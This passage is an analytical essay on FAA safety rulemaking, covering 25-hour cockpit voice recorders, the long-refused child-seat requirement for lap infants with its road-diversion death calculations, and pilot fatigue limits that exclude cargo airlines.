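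Pilots' unions worried about privacy, fearing leaks, discipline by employers and even prosecution. The Teamsters union argued that pilots who felt watched would talk less freely, which could lead to accidents. The FAA said its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. That addresses the fear of action by the FAA but not by employers, since the agency has no control over a recording once it returns the recorder to the airline. It told the pilots to take that up with the airlines. Aircraft built to the European rule have carried 25-hour recorders since 2021, so there should by now be some evidence of whether crews talk less, but the FAA didn't cite any in its reply.

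The NTSB objected that the FAA had left out existing aircraft. The FAA estimated that 23,273 aircraft would need new recorders at about $25,000 each, for a total of $582 million. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would reduce the total to about $338 million, but it had left out cargo aircraft and planes with six to nine passenger seats. The FAA's count therefore seems better. However, L3Harris, which makes recorders, said that airlines pay less than the catalogue price, so the actual cost may be lower.

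The FAA's other, weaker reason for not adding existing aircraft was legal. It cited a clause in the Act stating that nothing in the Act should be read as changing the scope of the FAA's proposal. But that clause doesn't obviously stop the FAA from changing the scope itself. The dispute matters less now because the Act covers existing airliners, but it still affects older business and private aircraft, which can keep their two-hour recorders.

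### What moved the rule

The low cost of 25-hour recorders helped. For a new aircraft, one costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour recorder, and manufacturers had already developed them for the international market. The FAA estimated the total cost over 20 years at $69.7 million in present value, at a 7 per cent discount rate.

The FAA could not quantify the benefits. A recorder prevents an accident only if the extra audio reveals something new, someone recommends a change as a result, and that change is made in time. L3Harris adapted Canadian work to estimate that fitting the recorders to existing aircraft would bring benefits of $31 million a year. The FAA declined to use the estimate because nobody could tell how much of any later improvement would be due to the recordings.

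The FAA calculated that the rule would pay for itself by preventing five deaths "at any time in the next 20 years", at $13.7 million each. Five is too low, because the calculation discounts the costs but not the benefits. At a 7 per cent discount rate, preventing a death ten years from now is worth about $7 million today, so the rule would have to prevent about ten deaths at that point to break even. Ten deaths in 20 years is still few for a rule that covers most of the country's new commercial aircraft, but the FAA had no evidence that the recorders would prevent that many.

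Europe's example made the rule easier to adopt but can't have been enough by itself, since the FAA waited eight years after the European decision to propose its own. As the NTSB's list of lost recordings grew, the FAA remained under pressure to act. The Alaska Airlines accident happened after the proposal and so can't explain it, though it may have encouraged Congress to extend the requirement to existing airliners.

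Congress made the clearest difference. Under the FAA's proposal, new airliners would have needed the recorders one year after the final rule, in February 2027. The Act brought this forward by 20 months, though the gain is smaller if the FAA would have finished sooner without having to fit its rule around the new law. Congress did not need a disaster to take up the subject, because it has to renew the FAA's legal authority every few years. Kingdon recognised that some policy windows open on a schedule like this.

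The recorder rule is a fairly clear counterexample to the claim that rules follow only deaths, though a modest one, because the rule helps investigators and does not directly protect anyone on board. The FAA took about 88 months to get from the NTSB's recommendation to a final rule on recorders, and about 112 months on cargo holds, despite the 110 deaths on ValuJet Flight 592. The deaths seem to have sped up the cargo-hold rule, but only 21 of the 112 months came after the crash, and nothing had hurried the rule before then.

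### How many recommendations the FAA adopts

The FAA and the NTSB "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time", according to an FAA fact sheet that the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel described. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives similar rates of 80.5 per cent for 1988 and 82.2 per cent for 2008, but these cover all recipients and all forms of transport.

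In the years between, the rate never moved by more than half a percentage point from one year to the next, which is suspiciously steady for a yearly figure. The rate listed for 2003 also matches the success rate the board announced that year for everything it had issued since 1967. The table therefore almost certainly shows a cumulative rate, so even a terrible year would barely change it. If the board had closed 11,000 recommendations with 82 per cent accepted, and recipients then accepted only half of the next 300, the rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

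An acceptance rate without a time limit also counts late action as success. The FAA acted on the NTSB's recommendation about flammable fuel tanks, but took nearly twelve years to issue the rule. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, applies a stricter measure to its own recommendations, which are mostly about management: the share an agency has carried out after five years. GAO (2026) reported a rate of 70 per cent for the Department of Transportation and 77 per cent for the government as a whole. GAO's recommendations differ too much from the NTSB's to compare the rates directly, but the public would learn more about the FAA from a five-year limit than from the board's running total.

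The number of open recommendations is no better as a guide. In 2003 the NTSB had 989, the fewest since 1975, and 335 of them concerned aviation. The number falls when an agency makes the recommended changes, but also when the board gives up on a recommendation the agency has refused and closes it.

### How long the FAA takes

Closing a recommendation "usually takes several years", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. GAO's 2001 audit of FAA rulemaking, now 25 years old, covered 76 significant rules from the fiscal years 1995 to 2000, 12 of which began with an NTSB recommendation. The FAA started work on about a third of those 12 within six months, but waited at least five years to start on another third. It was quicker with rules ordered by Congress, starting on about 60 per cent within six months, though it waited five years or more to start on a quarter of the rules Congress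 ordered. These figures exclude recommendations that the FAA refused or had not yet acted on, so the typical wait was probably longer.

The FAA took a median of two and a half years to publish a final rule after formally starting rulemaking. Six of the 29 rules it finished took ten years or more, and the median excludes projects still unfinished in 2000. After the comment period closed, the FAA took a median of 15 months, about as long as four other federal regulators. This suggests that much of the delay comes from how the government makes rules in general.

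In 1998 the FAA tried to speed up its rulemaking by setting up a steering committee and giving itself 450 days to get from the start of a project to a proposed rule. It had met that deadline in 47 per cent of projects in the three years before the reforms, but met it in only 19 per cent in the three years after. GAO found that managers had kept several layers of internal review and left difficult policy questions unresolved until late in the process. The FAA had also considered better staff training and rewards but never introduced them.

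GAO listed highly publicised accidents among the pressures that kept shifting the FAA's priorities. A crash can speed up one rule and slow down others, because the same staff write them all. The delayed rules are likely to be those for hazards that haven't yet killed anyone, which would make tombstone regulation partly self-perpetuating.

A newer cause of delay has little to do with accidents. In August 2025, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee lost its members when the Trump administration dissolved and reconstituted advisory committees across the government. The FAA had planned to have the committee work on new safety standards for electric aircraft engines. The trade publication AIN (2026) reported that GAO now doubts the FAA can meet Congress's May 2027 deadline for the standards.

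### When the FAA refuses

Counts of adopted recommendations give a trivial change the same weight as a major one, so an agency could adopt 80 per cent of the NTSB's recommendations and still refuse most of those that would save many lives. In March 2025 the federal pipeline regulator met an NTSB recommendation by issuing a bulletin that encouraged companies to adopt safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. The NTSB listed this among its achievements for the year, and it counts as much in the totals as fire suppression in 3,300 airliners.

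Not every FAA refusal is neglect. The NTSB asks only what would have prevented the last accident, while the FAA must also weigh costs, so some of the board's recommendations are likely to be too expensive. The board also admits, through its "reconsidered" grade, that some of its requests turn out to be mistaken.

Cost is the FAA's most common reason for refusing or delaying in the cases covered so far. The agency may also prefer a voluntary programme, as it did for safety management systems at charter airlines when Pimentel wrote, or want more analysis first. After the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, it said it would not adjust the airport's hourly limit on arrivals until it had completed a study in 2027, according to The Air Current.

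When the FAA says it needs more analysis, outsiders find that reason the hardest to judge, because its letters look much the same whether the agency is being careful or merely slow. They can use the FAA's own figures to check a stated cost, or to check its reason for refusing to require child seats, which was that the rule might kill more children than it saved.

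## Child seats on aircraft: a rule refused because it might cost lives

The FAA lets an adult hold a child under two on their lap, so the child needs neither a seat nor a ticket. The NTSB has wanted to end this exception since 1990, and the FAA agrees that infants are safer in child seats. It refuses to require them because some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and it expects the extra road deaths to outnumber the deaths prevented in the air.

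The child-seat case resembles that of the DC-10 cargo door, because the FAA knew of the hazard, a remedy existed and the agency had the power to order it. But "tombstone regulation", meaning rules changed only after people die, doesn't quite fit, since infants have died and the FAA still hasn't changed the rule. Whether the agency deserves blame depends on its calculation that requiring child seats might increase deaths.

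### United 232 and the NTSB's recommendations

Adults have held infants on their laps since commercial flying began in the 1920s, because the seats of the time could not restrain a baby. According to the NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), child seats for cars became widely available in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the mid-1980s every state required them for young children. Aviation rules still allowed infants to fly on an adult's lap.

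On 19 July 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled the hydraulic systems. The pilots could steer only by varying the thrust of the remaining engines, and the aircraft cartwheeled and burned as it landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

Four of the passengers were lap-held children. The NTSB gives their ages as 11 to 26 months, so the oldest should have had a seat. As instructed, the parents put the children on the cabin floor and tried to hold them there while bracing themselves. Three parents later said they could not hold on to their children. One mother could not find her 11-month-old daughter after the crash, but another passenger heard the child crying, went back into the wreck and rescued her. A 23-month-old boy died from smoke.

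In May 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to require child restraints for infants and small children. The FAA declined in 1992, but it required airlines to accept approved child seats that parents brought. In July 1994 a USAir DC-9 crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, and a nine-month-old girl died after her mother, who survived, lost hold of her. The NTSB repeated its request in 1995 and 2010, and eventually closed both recommendations, classifying the FAA's response as "unacceptable action".

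### From the 1995 report to the 2005 refusal

Congress ordered a study in 1994. The report, published in 1995, estimated that a child-seat rule would save about five infants on aircraft in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths, because about 20 per cent of the families would drive instead of flying. The FAA expected a net loss of life even if infants paid only a quarter of the full fare.

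A White House commission recommended mandatory child seats in 1997, and the next year the FAA asked for public comments. Most of the roughly 150 replies supported a requirement. The agency was drafting a proposed rule when it told the NTSB in January 2004 that it would run an education campaign instead, according to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51 to the Federal Aviation Administration* (2004).

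The FAA withdrew the project in August 2005. Its notice, *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), describes a 1999 study in which the Department of Transportation corrected two assumptions in the 1995 report. The Department now assumed that some families would cancel a distant trip or go somewhere nearer instead of driving the whole way, and that those who did drive would tend to be small families, for whom an extra ticket is a larger share of the cost. It still found a net increase in deaths.

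*FAA says child safety seats not mandated in airliners* (2005), by the pilots' association AOPA, reported a new estimate of 13 to 42 extra road deaths in ten years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, supported the FAA's decision not to require the seats.

### The 2011 calculation

The FAA set out its reasoning most fully in the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs Related to Requiring the Use of Child Restraint Systems* (2011). For a period of ten years, it runs as follows:

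1. Child seats would have prevented three infant deaths in US airline accidents in the previous 32 years: at Denver in 1987, Sioux City in 1989 and Charlotte in 1994. Flying had since become much safer, so the FAA expected a rule to save at most one infant in the next 10 to 15 years.
2. The average family party with an infant buys 2.2 tickets. Having to buy 3.2 would raise its fare by 45 per cent.
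3. About 1 per cent of passengers are lap infants, so the rule would affect about 80 million family trips.
4. A third of the families flying less than 500 miles would drive instead. The share falls with distance, to 5 per cent for trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. In total, 11.3 million family trips, or 14.2 per cent, would move to the road.
5. These families would drive 6.4 billion miles.
6. At 11.3 deaths per billion vehicle miles, 72 people would die.

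The death rate in the last step allows for the relative safety of interstate highways, the number of people in the car and parents' tendency to drive carefully. For careful driving, the FAA multiplied the rate by 0.53, a figure it attributed to a 2003 paper by three paediatricians. In that paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for driving on rural interstates, which the FAA had already taken into account. The paper's adjustments for the driver's age and sobriety multiply to 0.42. Using that figure would reduce the 72 deaths to about 57, far too small a difference to change the conclusion.

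If moving 14.2 per cent of families to the road causes 72 deaths, moving about 0.2 per cent causes one (14.2 / 72). So on the FAA's figures, a rule that saved one infant would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one family in 500 drove instead of flying.

### Why the paediatricians' threshold is higher

In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated a much higher break-even point. They found that a rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5.4 per cent of families switched to driving. Under other plausible assumptions, the threshold was usually 5 to 10 per cent. They did not estimate how many families would switch.

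Both thresholds come from the same comparison:

break-even share = infant deaths prevented per family trip by air / net deaths caused per family trip moved to the road

The table shows the figures behind each threshold. Newman and colleagues counted each boarding of an aircraft as a trip.

| | Newman and colleagues | FAA, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths prevented per million family trips by air | 0.062 | 0.0125 |
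| Extra miles driven per diverted trip | 300 | 564 |
| Road deaths per billion vehicle miles | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Road deaths per million diverted trips | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Air deaths avoided per million diverted trips | 0.8 | not counted |
| Net deaths per million diverted trips | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Break-even share | about 5% | 0.2% |

Newman and colleagues' estimate of the benefit is five times the FAA's, mainly because they used the accident record of 1982 to 2001, when flying was more dangerous. Their estimate of the harm is less than a fifth of the FAA's, because they assumed shorter drives and safer drivers and subtracted the deaths that families would avoid by not flying. In 2003 that subtraction removed about 40 per cent of the harm, but at the accident rates of 2011 it would have removed almost none.

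Most of the gap therefore comes from the improvement in airline safety. The threshold falls from 5.4 to about 0.6 per cent if we keep Newman and colleagues' assumptions about driving, use the FAA's estimate of one infant saved in ten years, and ignore the now tiny number of air deaths avoided.

It is much clearer that the rule would cause a net loss of life than how large that loss would be. If 14.2 per cent of families drove instead of flying, Newman and colleagues' figures would imply a net loss of about seven lives in ten years, not 71.

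Newman and colleagues' calculation covers deaths in the whole family, though people also often describe it as covering infants alone. In its 2005 notice, for example, the FAA said they had found a net increase in deaths among children under two. If infants accounted for a third of the road deaths, the break-even share for infants alone would be about 16 per cent, close to the FAA's estimates of how many families would drive. On the 2011 figures, perhaps 22 of the 72 deaths would be infants', still far more than the one infant saved.

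### Would families drive?

The FAA based its diversion rates on research into how air travellers respond to fares, but conceded that nobody had established how many would switch to driving. It called one-third a cautious figure for short trips because 95 per cent of all travellers already drive those distances. But the families in question had chosen to fly when they could have driven, perhaps because they disliked long drives with a baby or needed to arrive quickly.

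In its 2004 analysis, the NTSB examined road deaths rather than disputing the FAA's model. It looked at three occasions when air travel fell sharply: the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the Gulf War in 1991 and the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Deaths in cars and light trucks fell in all three years. They rose by slightly more than 1 per cent between 2000 and 2002, but deaths among vehicle occupants under five fell from 539 to 472. The board found no clear link between people flying less and deaths on the road.

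An effect of the size the FAA predicted would not show up in these figures. The predicted 72 deaths amount to about seven a year, while nearly 43,000 people died on US roads in 2004, according to AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). Changes in the economy, the weather or drink-driving could easily hide a difference of seven deaths. The NTSB acknowledged that deaths among young children fell partly because more of them were travelling in child seats.

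The FAA's conclusion does not depend on a precise figure for how many families would drive, though the board was right that nobody had measured this. The FAA's estimate of the diversion rate would have to be 72 times too high for the rule to break even. It is hard to believe that a 45 per cent fare rise would make fewer than one family in 500 drive.

Transport Canada reached a similar conclusion. Keefe's *Lap babies still allowed on planes after door plug blowout* reports that Canada's accident investigators recommended child restraints after a lap-held infant died in a 2012 crash. Transport Canada estimated that requiring them would cause at least ten road deaths in a decade and might save one infant. It expected families to drive an extra 164 million kilometres a year, which implies about ten deaths per billion miles, close to the FAA's rate. The agreement is only modest support, since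 Transport Canada used the same kind of reasoning.

### Who would pay for the seat?

The case for a rule looks stronger if airlines don't charge infants full fare. Most major US airlines introduced half-price infant fares in 1997. In 2004 the NTSB noted that more than a quarter of airline seats were empty, and it saw no reason why discounted or free infant travel should cost airlines many adult fares. But by 2011 aircraft were 83 per cent full, and after the 2024 door-plug accident Keefe found that most US airlines offered no child discounts.

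Airlines could instead spread the cost over all their passengers. Infants make up about 1 per cent of the people on board, so average fares would rise by no more than about 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice an increase that small, but about 30 times as many people would pay it. If travellers respond in proportion to price, about two-thirds as many people would switch to driving as under the FAA's assumption. The real number would probably be lower, because business travellers care less about fares, but some people would still switch.

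Even if no families drove instead of flying, the seats would be an expensive way to save lives. Newman and colleagues calculated that if a seat added $200 to each round trip, each death prevented would cost about $1.3 billion. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life, the rule would pass a cost-benefit test only if a seat cost about $2 or less per round trip.

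The case against requiring child seats doesn't apply in the same way to private flights, where families don't buy tickets. The NTSB noted this in 2010, when it asked the FAA to require child restraints on private aircraft. An infant's seat might still displace another passenger, but the argument about fares gives the FAA no reason to keep the exception for private flights.

### Are three deaths enough to measure the risk?

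Three deaths in 32 years are a small sample, and the NTSB objected to making predictions from such numbers. It gave the example of one year with no fatal airline accidents and another with two. An ordinary bell curve fitted to those figures gives a 16 per cent chance that a future year will have fewer than zero accidents, which is impossible.

Three deaths in 32 years are too few for a bell curve, but statistical methods for rare events give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.7 deaths per decade. The true range is somewhat wider because one bad crash could kill several infants at once, but only an extraordinary run of such crashes would match the FAA's estimate of road deaths.

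A count of deaths leaves out close calls. In 2017, turbulence on an Embraer 170 threw a lap-held child several rows away from her mother, but she was unhurt. In a 1987 crash at Denver, a six-week-old on an adult's lap was the only passenger to escape without injury.

Including injuries wouldn't strengthen the case for a rule, however. The FAA estimated that the extra driving would cause about 1,400 serious injuries over ten years. Its count of injuries in the air was crude and didn't list those from turbulence separately, but road crashes injure so many people that a better count is unlikely to reverse the result.

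### Equal protection for infants

The NTSB's moral argument, that an infant deserves the same protection as everyone else on board, doesn't depend on any of these estimates. In its 2004 analysis the board called the age limit arbitrary and compared it to exempting passengers over 80 from wearing seat belts. It also pointed out that passengers must stow their bags for take-off and landing, in case the bags hit someone, but may hold a child of the same size and weight.

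Christopher Hart, then the board's vice chairman, took the point about age further in a dissent from the 2010 recommendations. He thought it futile to repeat a request the FAA had already refused, and wanted to ask whether there was still a scientific basis for setting the cutoff at age two. He argued that if the parents of a one-year-old would drive to avoid paying for a seat, so would the parents of a five-year-old or a ten-year-old.

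Hart was right that the age limit is a historical accident. But a new seat requirement for infants would put more families on the road, while keeping the existing one for older children does not, because their parents already pay for seats. The FAA's argument might even favour letting three-year-olds fly free on laps, if adults could hold them safely enough. The 2011 paper does not discuss this, which suggests that the FAA was defending an existing exception rather than looking for the age limit that would save the most lives.

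The disagreement is also about which deaths a safety agency should count. *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes* (Bishai, 2003), an editorial published alongside Newman and colleagues' paper, called this a dispute about statistical lives. Investigators can name the infant whom a child seat would have saved in an air crash, but after a car crash nobody can tell whether the family would have flown if the fare had been $100 lower. Bishai quoted Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith, who accused the FAA of protecting "theoretical children driving in cars" at the expense of real ones, and replied that the children in the cars really die too.

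Bishai's reply seems right. Equal protection is a good principle for people who are already on the aircraft, but it doesn't protect a family that drives because of the rule. The FAA would know that its rule was likely to cause some deaths on the road, and the infants wouldn't have chosen to drive. Both points weigh against the argument that the FAA is responsible only for aviation and that parents choose to drive at their own risk.

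Critics have also called the whole argument weak. A 2019 paper in Pediatric Emergency Care, quoted by Keefe, compared it to opposing airbags because they might make cars so expensive that families bought motorcycles. The comparison fails mainly because an airbag raises the price of a car by far less than 45 per cent.

### Lap belts, empty seats and airline-supplied seats

Some airlines abroad use a small belt for the infant. In India, airlines may supply one on request, according to ABP Live's *Flight Ticket Rules For Kids*. These belts require no extra ticket, so they avoid the problem of families driving instead.

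The FAA doesn't allow lap belts or harnesses for infants during take-off and landing. In a crash, an adult wearing only a lap belt folds forward, and if a child is strapped to the adult, this can crush the child against the seat in front. An FAA researcher told an NTSB forum that the same movement endangers an unrestrained infant (Rosenkrans, 2011, *Collective Wisdom*). The infant may also fly out of the adult's arms. After testing several devices in 1994, the FAA concluded that some could leave children worse off than the permitted alternatives, and in 1996 it banned harnesses during take-off and landing.

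Newman and colleagues suggested that a belt or harness could be more useful in turbulence during the rest of the flight. FAA rules do not forbid using one then, though airlines may. In *Allow Carriers on Planes* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman praised the FAA's refusal to ban lap travel as thoughtful rulemaking and asked the agency to apply the same reasoning to the cloth carriers in which parents wear their babies. He pointed out that the 1994 study did not test them.

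A better compromise would be for airlines to seat parents next to an empty seat whenever a flight isn't full and let them use a child seat there free of charge. The FAA modelled a version of this in 1995 and found it far superior to requiring child seats. It would not protect infants on full flights, but it would cost airlines little and give families no reason to drive instead.

In 2008, Virgin Atlantic introduced its own seat for babies up to six months old. It recommended that parents book a discounted place for the seat but lent the seat free, even at boarding if possible. Supplying seats also helps because ordinary car seats don't always work well on aircraft. Most forward-facing car seats failed FAA tests in the 1990s because they were incompatible with aircraft lap belts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Car Seats Don't Earn Their Wings*.

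### After the Alaska Airlines door plug

When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, three lap-held children were on board. They were at least five rows from the hole, and their caregivers managed to hold on to them. The force of the escaping air pulled clothing and belongings from passengers sitting closer. At a higher altitude, where the difference in pressure is greater, an adult near the hole would have been less likely to keep hold of a child.

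The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), criticised the FAA for relying on parents to use child seats voluntarily, but made no new recommendation to require them. It repeated requests from 2021 that the FAA study why parents do or don't use child seats and use the findings to encourage more parents to use them, and that airline associations run programmes with the same aim. Thomas Chapman, an NTSB member, told CNN (2025) that "we just have not been able to persuade FAA" to require the seats. The FAA replied that it would carefully consider the recommendations and that the safest place for a child under two was in an approved child restraint.

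The rule was still the same in September 2026. Lap travel remains legal, but the FAA "strongly discourages" it in *Flying with Children*, its advice to parents.

The study that the NTSB wants could provide some of the missing evidence, particularly if the FAA asked parents what they would do if they had to buy a seat. At the 2010 forum, neither the FAA nor the airlines' association had figures on how many infants travelled in child seats and how many on laps. Newman and colleagues warned that parents' answers might not match what they would actually do, and thought further research was very unlikely to change the case against a mandate. The study could still show whether letting parents use empty seats for free would persuade more of them to bring a child seat on board.

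## Pilot fatigue limits and the exclusion of cargo airlines

In December 2011 the FAA set new limits on the working hours of passenger airline pilots. It left cargo pilots under the old limits because it expected the cost to cargo airlines to far exceed the value of the accidents prevented.

### From the 1995 proposal to the 2011 rule

The NTSB has made recommendations about pilot fatigue since 1972. In December 1995 the FAA proposed stricter duty limits. The NTSB, NASA and two pilots' unions thought the limits would improve safety, according to the FAA (2010). But many industry associations objected to the cost and said the FAA lacked the safety data to justify the limits, and the FAA never finished the rule.

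In October 2004 a Corporate Airlines commuter plane hit trees short of the runway at Kirksville, Missouri, and 13 of the 15 people on board died. The NTSB concluded that pilot fatigue had probably contributed. In 2006 it asked the FAA to write limits that accounted for the duty day's length, starting time and workload.

A less obvious case of fatigue revived the subject. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and fell on a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and a man in the house. The captain had overridden a safety system as the plane lost lift, and investigators faulted the airline's training. The pilots were tired, but the NTSB stopped short of blaming fatigue (Claims Journal, *UPS Crash Probe Reveals Night Flight Danger From Tired Pilots*, 2014).

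In June 2009 the FAA set up an advisory committee on fatigue and gave it about six weeks to finish its work. That November it withdrew the 1995 proposal as outdated. In August 2010 Congress passed a law that required new duty limits within a year and greatly raised the experience requirement for new airline pilots. The FAA issued the limits on 21 December 2011, nearly five months late.

The Colgan crash was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense, but it drew attention to pilot fatigue, which was not clearly a cause. Training was more closely tied to the cause. The FAA had been revising its training rules since 1999, but airlines did not expect to have to meet the new requirements until 2019.

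### What the rule requires

The old rules let airlines keep pilots on duty for up to 16 hours at any time of day or night. Charter and cargo airlines could schedule 30 hours if they carried extra pilots, so that the crew could take turns sleeping. The final rule, the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), made these main changes for passenger flights:

- Without extra pilots, the longest duty period an airline can schedule is 14 hours, and only for duty at the times of day when people are most alert. The limit is lower at night and for pilots who make several flights.
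- Pilots without relief can spend eight or nine hours at the controls, depending on when their duty starts.
- They must have ten hours off before duty, with an opportunity for eight hours' sleep, and 30 consecutive hours off each week instead of 24.
- They can work up to five nights in a row if they get a chance to sleep for at least two hours each night. Otherwise the limit is three.
- A pilot who is not properly rested must not fly.

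The FAA cited a 2003 study by Jeffrey Goode, who compared the duty periods of pilots in accidents with those of pilots in general. Duty periods of 13 hours or more were more than five and a half times as common among the pilots in accidents.

The FAA's 2010 proposal covered cargo airlines too, on the grounds that the causes of fatigue are universal. In the final rule, the FAA used the same argument to refuse an exemption for passenger charters. It excluded cargo airlines on the grounds that their accidents would do less harm, but did not claim that their pilots were less tired.

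### How the cost-benefit test split the rule

For passenger airlines, the FAA looked at six fatigue-related accidents in a recent ten-year period and estimated that the rule would have been 52.5 per cent effective at preventing them, which would save about six lives a year. Counting $6.2 million per life and the value of the aircraft, it put the benefits at $376 million over ten years, slightly less than the cost of $390 million.

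The FAA also made a higher estimate. It took the three accidents in which everyone on board had died, and assumed that future ones would involve a somewhat larger regional jet carrying 72 people:

3 accidents × 0.525 × $454.6 million per accident = $716 million

It adopted the passenger rule, arguing that less fatigue would also improve pilots' long-term health, which it had not tried to value.

Applying the rule to cargo airlines would have cost them an estimated $306 million. A cargo crash usually kills only the crew, so the FAA valued preventing one at $20 million to $33 million. The rule would have had to prevent nine to 15 fatal cargo crashes in ten years to cover its cost. The FAA allowed cargo airlines to adopt the new limits voluntarily, and the Secretary of Transportation, Ray LaHood, urged them to do so. By late 2012 none had, according to Claims Journal.

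The Independent Pilots Association, which represents UPS pilots, sued the day after the FAA announced the rule. While preparing its defence, the FAA discovered that it had left out some of the cost to cargo airlines. It asked the court to pause the case and had the Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, check the analysis. The first correction, in December 2012, raised the estimated cargo cost to $550 million. The final correction, the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), lowered it to $452 million but also reduced the estimate of the benefits. The table gives the totals before discounting, in millions of dollars.

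| | Passenger, 2011 | Passenger, 2014 | Cargo, 2011 | Cargo, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, lower estimate | 376 | 401 | 20 | 3 |
| Benefits, higher estimate | 716 | 757 | 33 | 10 |
| Cost | 390 | 462 | 306 | 452 |

The union sued to bring cargo airlines under the rule, but the lawsuit exposed an error that made their exclusion easier to defend.

The estimated benefits fell partly because the accident record contained only one relevant cargo accident. The FAA first assumed that the rule would have been 75 per cent effective against it. The Cargo Airline Association then pointed out that the crew's schedule would have complied with the new limits, and the FAA lowered the figure to 15 per cent. At 75 per cent, the estimated benefits would have been roughly $15 million to $50 million, still far below the cost.

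Cost is enough to explain the exclusion without lobbying. Even on the higher estimate of benefits, the cargo limits would have cost $45 for every dollar of benefit. AIN's *Pilots Say Cargo Lobby Influenced FAA Fatigue Rule* (2012) reported that pilots' unions blamed lobbying, and cargo airlines did ask for the exclusion. The FAA also does not always apply the cost-benefit test strictly, since it adopted the fuel tank inerting rule at an estimated loss.

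### UPS Flight 1354

On 14 August 2013, five months before the passenger limits took effect, a UPS Airbus A300 crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, at 4:47 a.m., killing both pilots. The Associated Press (2014) reported that during the flight they had complained about the FAA exempting cargo pilots from the stricter scheduling rules.

The pilots had not set up the flight computer correctly for the approach. When the autopilot did not follow the planned descent, the captain switched to another mode without telling the first officer. The aircraft descended too fast, and the first officer did not make two required callouts as it reached the lowest altitude permitted without the runway in sight.

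The NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) gives the probable cause as the pilots' decision to continue the approach and their failure to monitor their altitude. The board listed the first officer's fatigue as a contributing factor because she had slept too little in her time off and the crash happened at an hour when people are naturally sleepy. It was less certain about the captain's fatigue. Wings' *Multiple pilot errors noted in fatal UPS crash* reports that UPS disputed the fatigue finding because the captain had not flown for ten days and the first officer had been off for eight of the previous ten. This objection is weak because days off do not guarantee sleep, particularly before a night flight.

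The NTSB also found that the pilots' schedule would have complied with the passenger limits, so the crash did little to support extending those limits to cargo airlines. Other changes might have done more to prevent it. UPS had not switched on the automatic altitude callouts available on its A300s, and the board thought these could have alerted the pilots in time. The first officer could have called in fatigued, but UPS deducted time for some fatigue calls from pilots' sick leave. The board asked the company and the union to review whether the fatigue-call system was really non-punitive.

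Even if the new limits had been certain to prevent this crash, the benefit would have been about $20 million by the FAA's 2011 figures, roughly 7 per cent of the cost of extending the limits to cargo airlines.

### The court case and the bills in Congress

In the 2010 law, Congress had told the FAA to base the limits on the best available scientific information and to consider 12 factors, none of which mentioned cost. The union argued that this ruled out a cost-benefit test. Its president, Robert Travis, said in Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012) that Congress had not meant to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right". The FAA relied on the last factor, which let it consider any other matters it thought appropriate.

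In March 2016, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FAA in *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The court held that the FAA could reasonably consider costs, but it did not require the agency to exclude cargo airlines, so the FAA or Congress could still end the exclusion.

Members of Congress have tried to extend the fatigue limits for passenger airline pilots to cargo pilots since April 2012, when the first Safe Skies Act was introduced, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots' union files brief against FAA over pilot rest ruling*. They introduced two more bills in early 2026. One, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe Skies Act of 2026* (2026), went to the House transport committee in February. It would require the FAA to make the change within 30 days, without asking for public comments, according to PolicyRisk's *Safe Skies Act of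 2026*.

The exclusion remains in force in 2026. The Independent Pilots Association's *One Level of Safety*, a campaign page for the bill, argues that cargo pilots often fly overnight, share runways and airspace with airliners, and fly over the same communities. Opponents reply that cargo pilots fly fewer hours and that airlines have invested in places for them to sleep while workers sort the freight. Congress has not acted, probably because no fatal cargo crash has created the kind of pressure that followed the Colgan crash. The crash of Flight 1354 killed no passengers, and the pilots' schedule met the stricter limits.

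### How a safe record blocks the next rule

The passenger limits show how much a cost-benefit analysis can depend on a few crashes. Each of the three worst accidents added about $239 million to the higher estimate of benefits. The rule would still have passed the cost-benefit test with two of those accidents in the record but would have failed with only one, even though pilots would have been just as tired.

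Chance alone could produce such a record. If crashes of this kind averaged three per decade, about one decade in five would have one or none, and an analyst using data from such a decade would have recommended against the rule.

Airlines had also objected to the FAA's use of 20 years of accidents, because flying had become safer in that time. The FAA shortened the period to ten years, which removed the crash of a Boeing 757 and left only smaller aircraft among the worst accidents. The FAA still acknowledged that fatigue was a risk on large airliners. Including older accidents can exaggerate today's risk, but excluding them made the FAA's small sample even smaller.

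Bill Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, said in 2012 that the country's extraordinary safety record might be the biggest reason the FAA could not act proactively. Under a cost-benefit test, a good record makes a new rule harder to justify. The test is meant to have this effect when flying really is safer, but it gives the wrong result when the record is good only by luck.

### The case for the test

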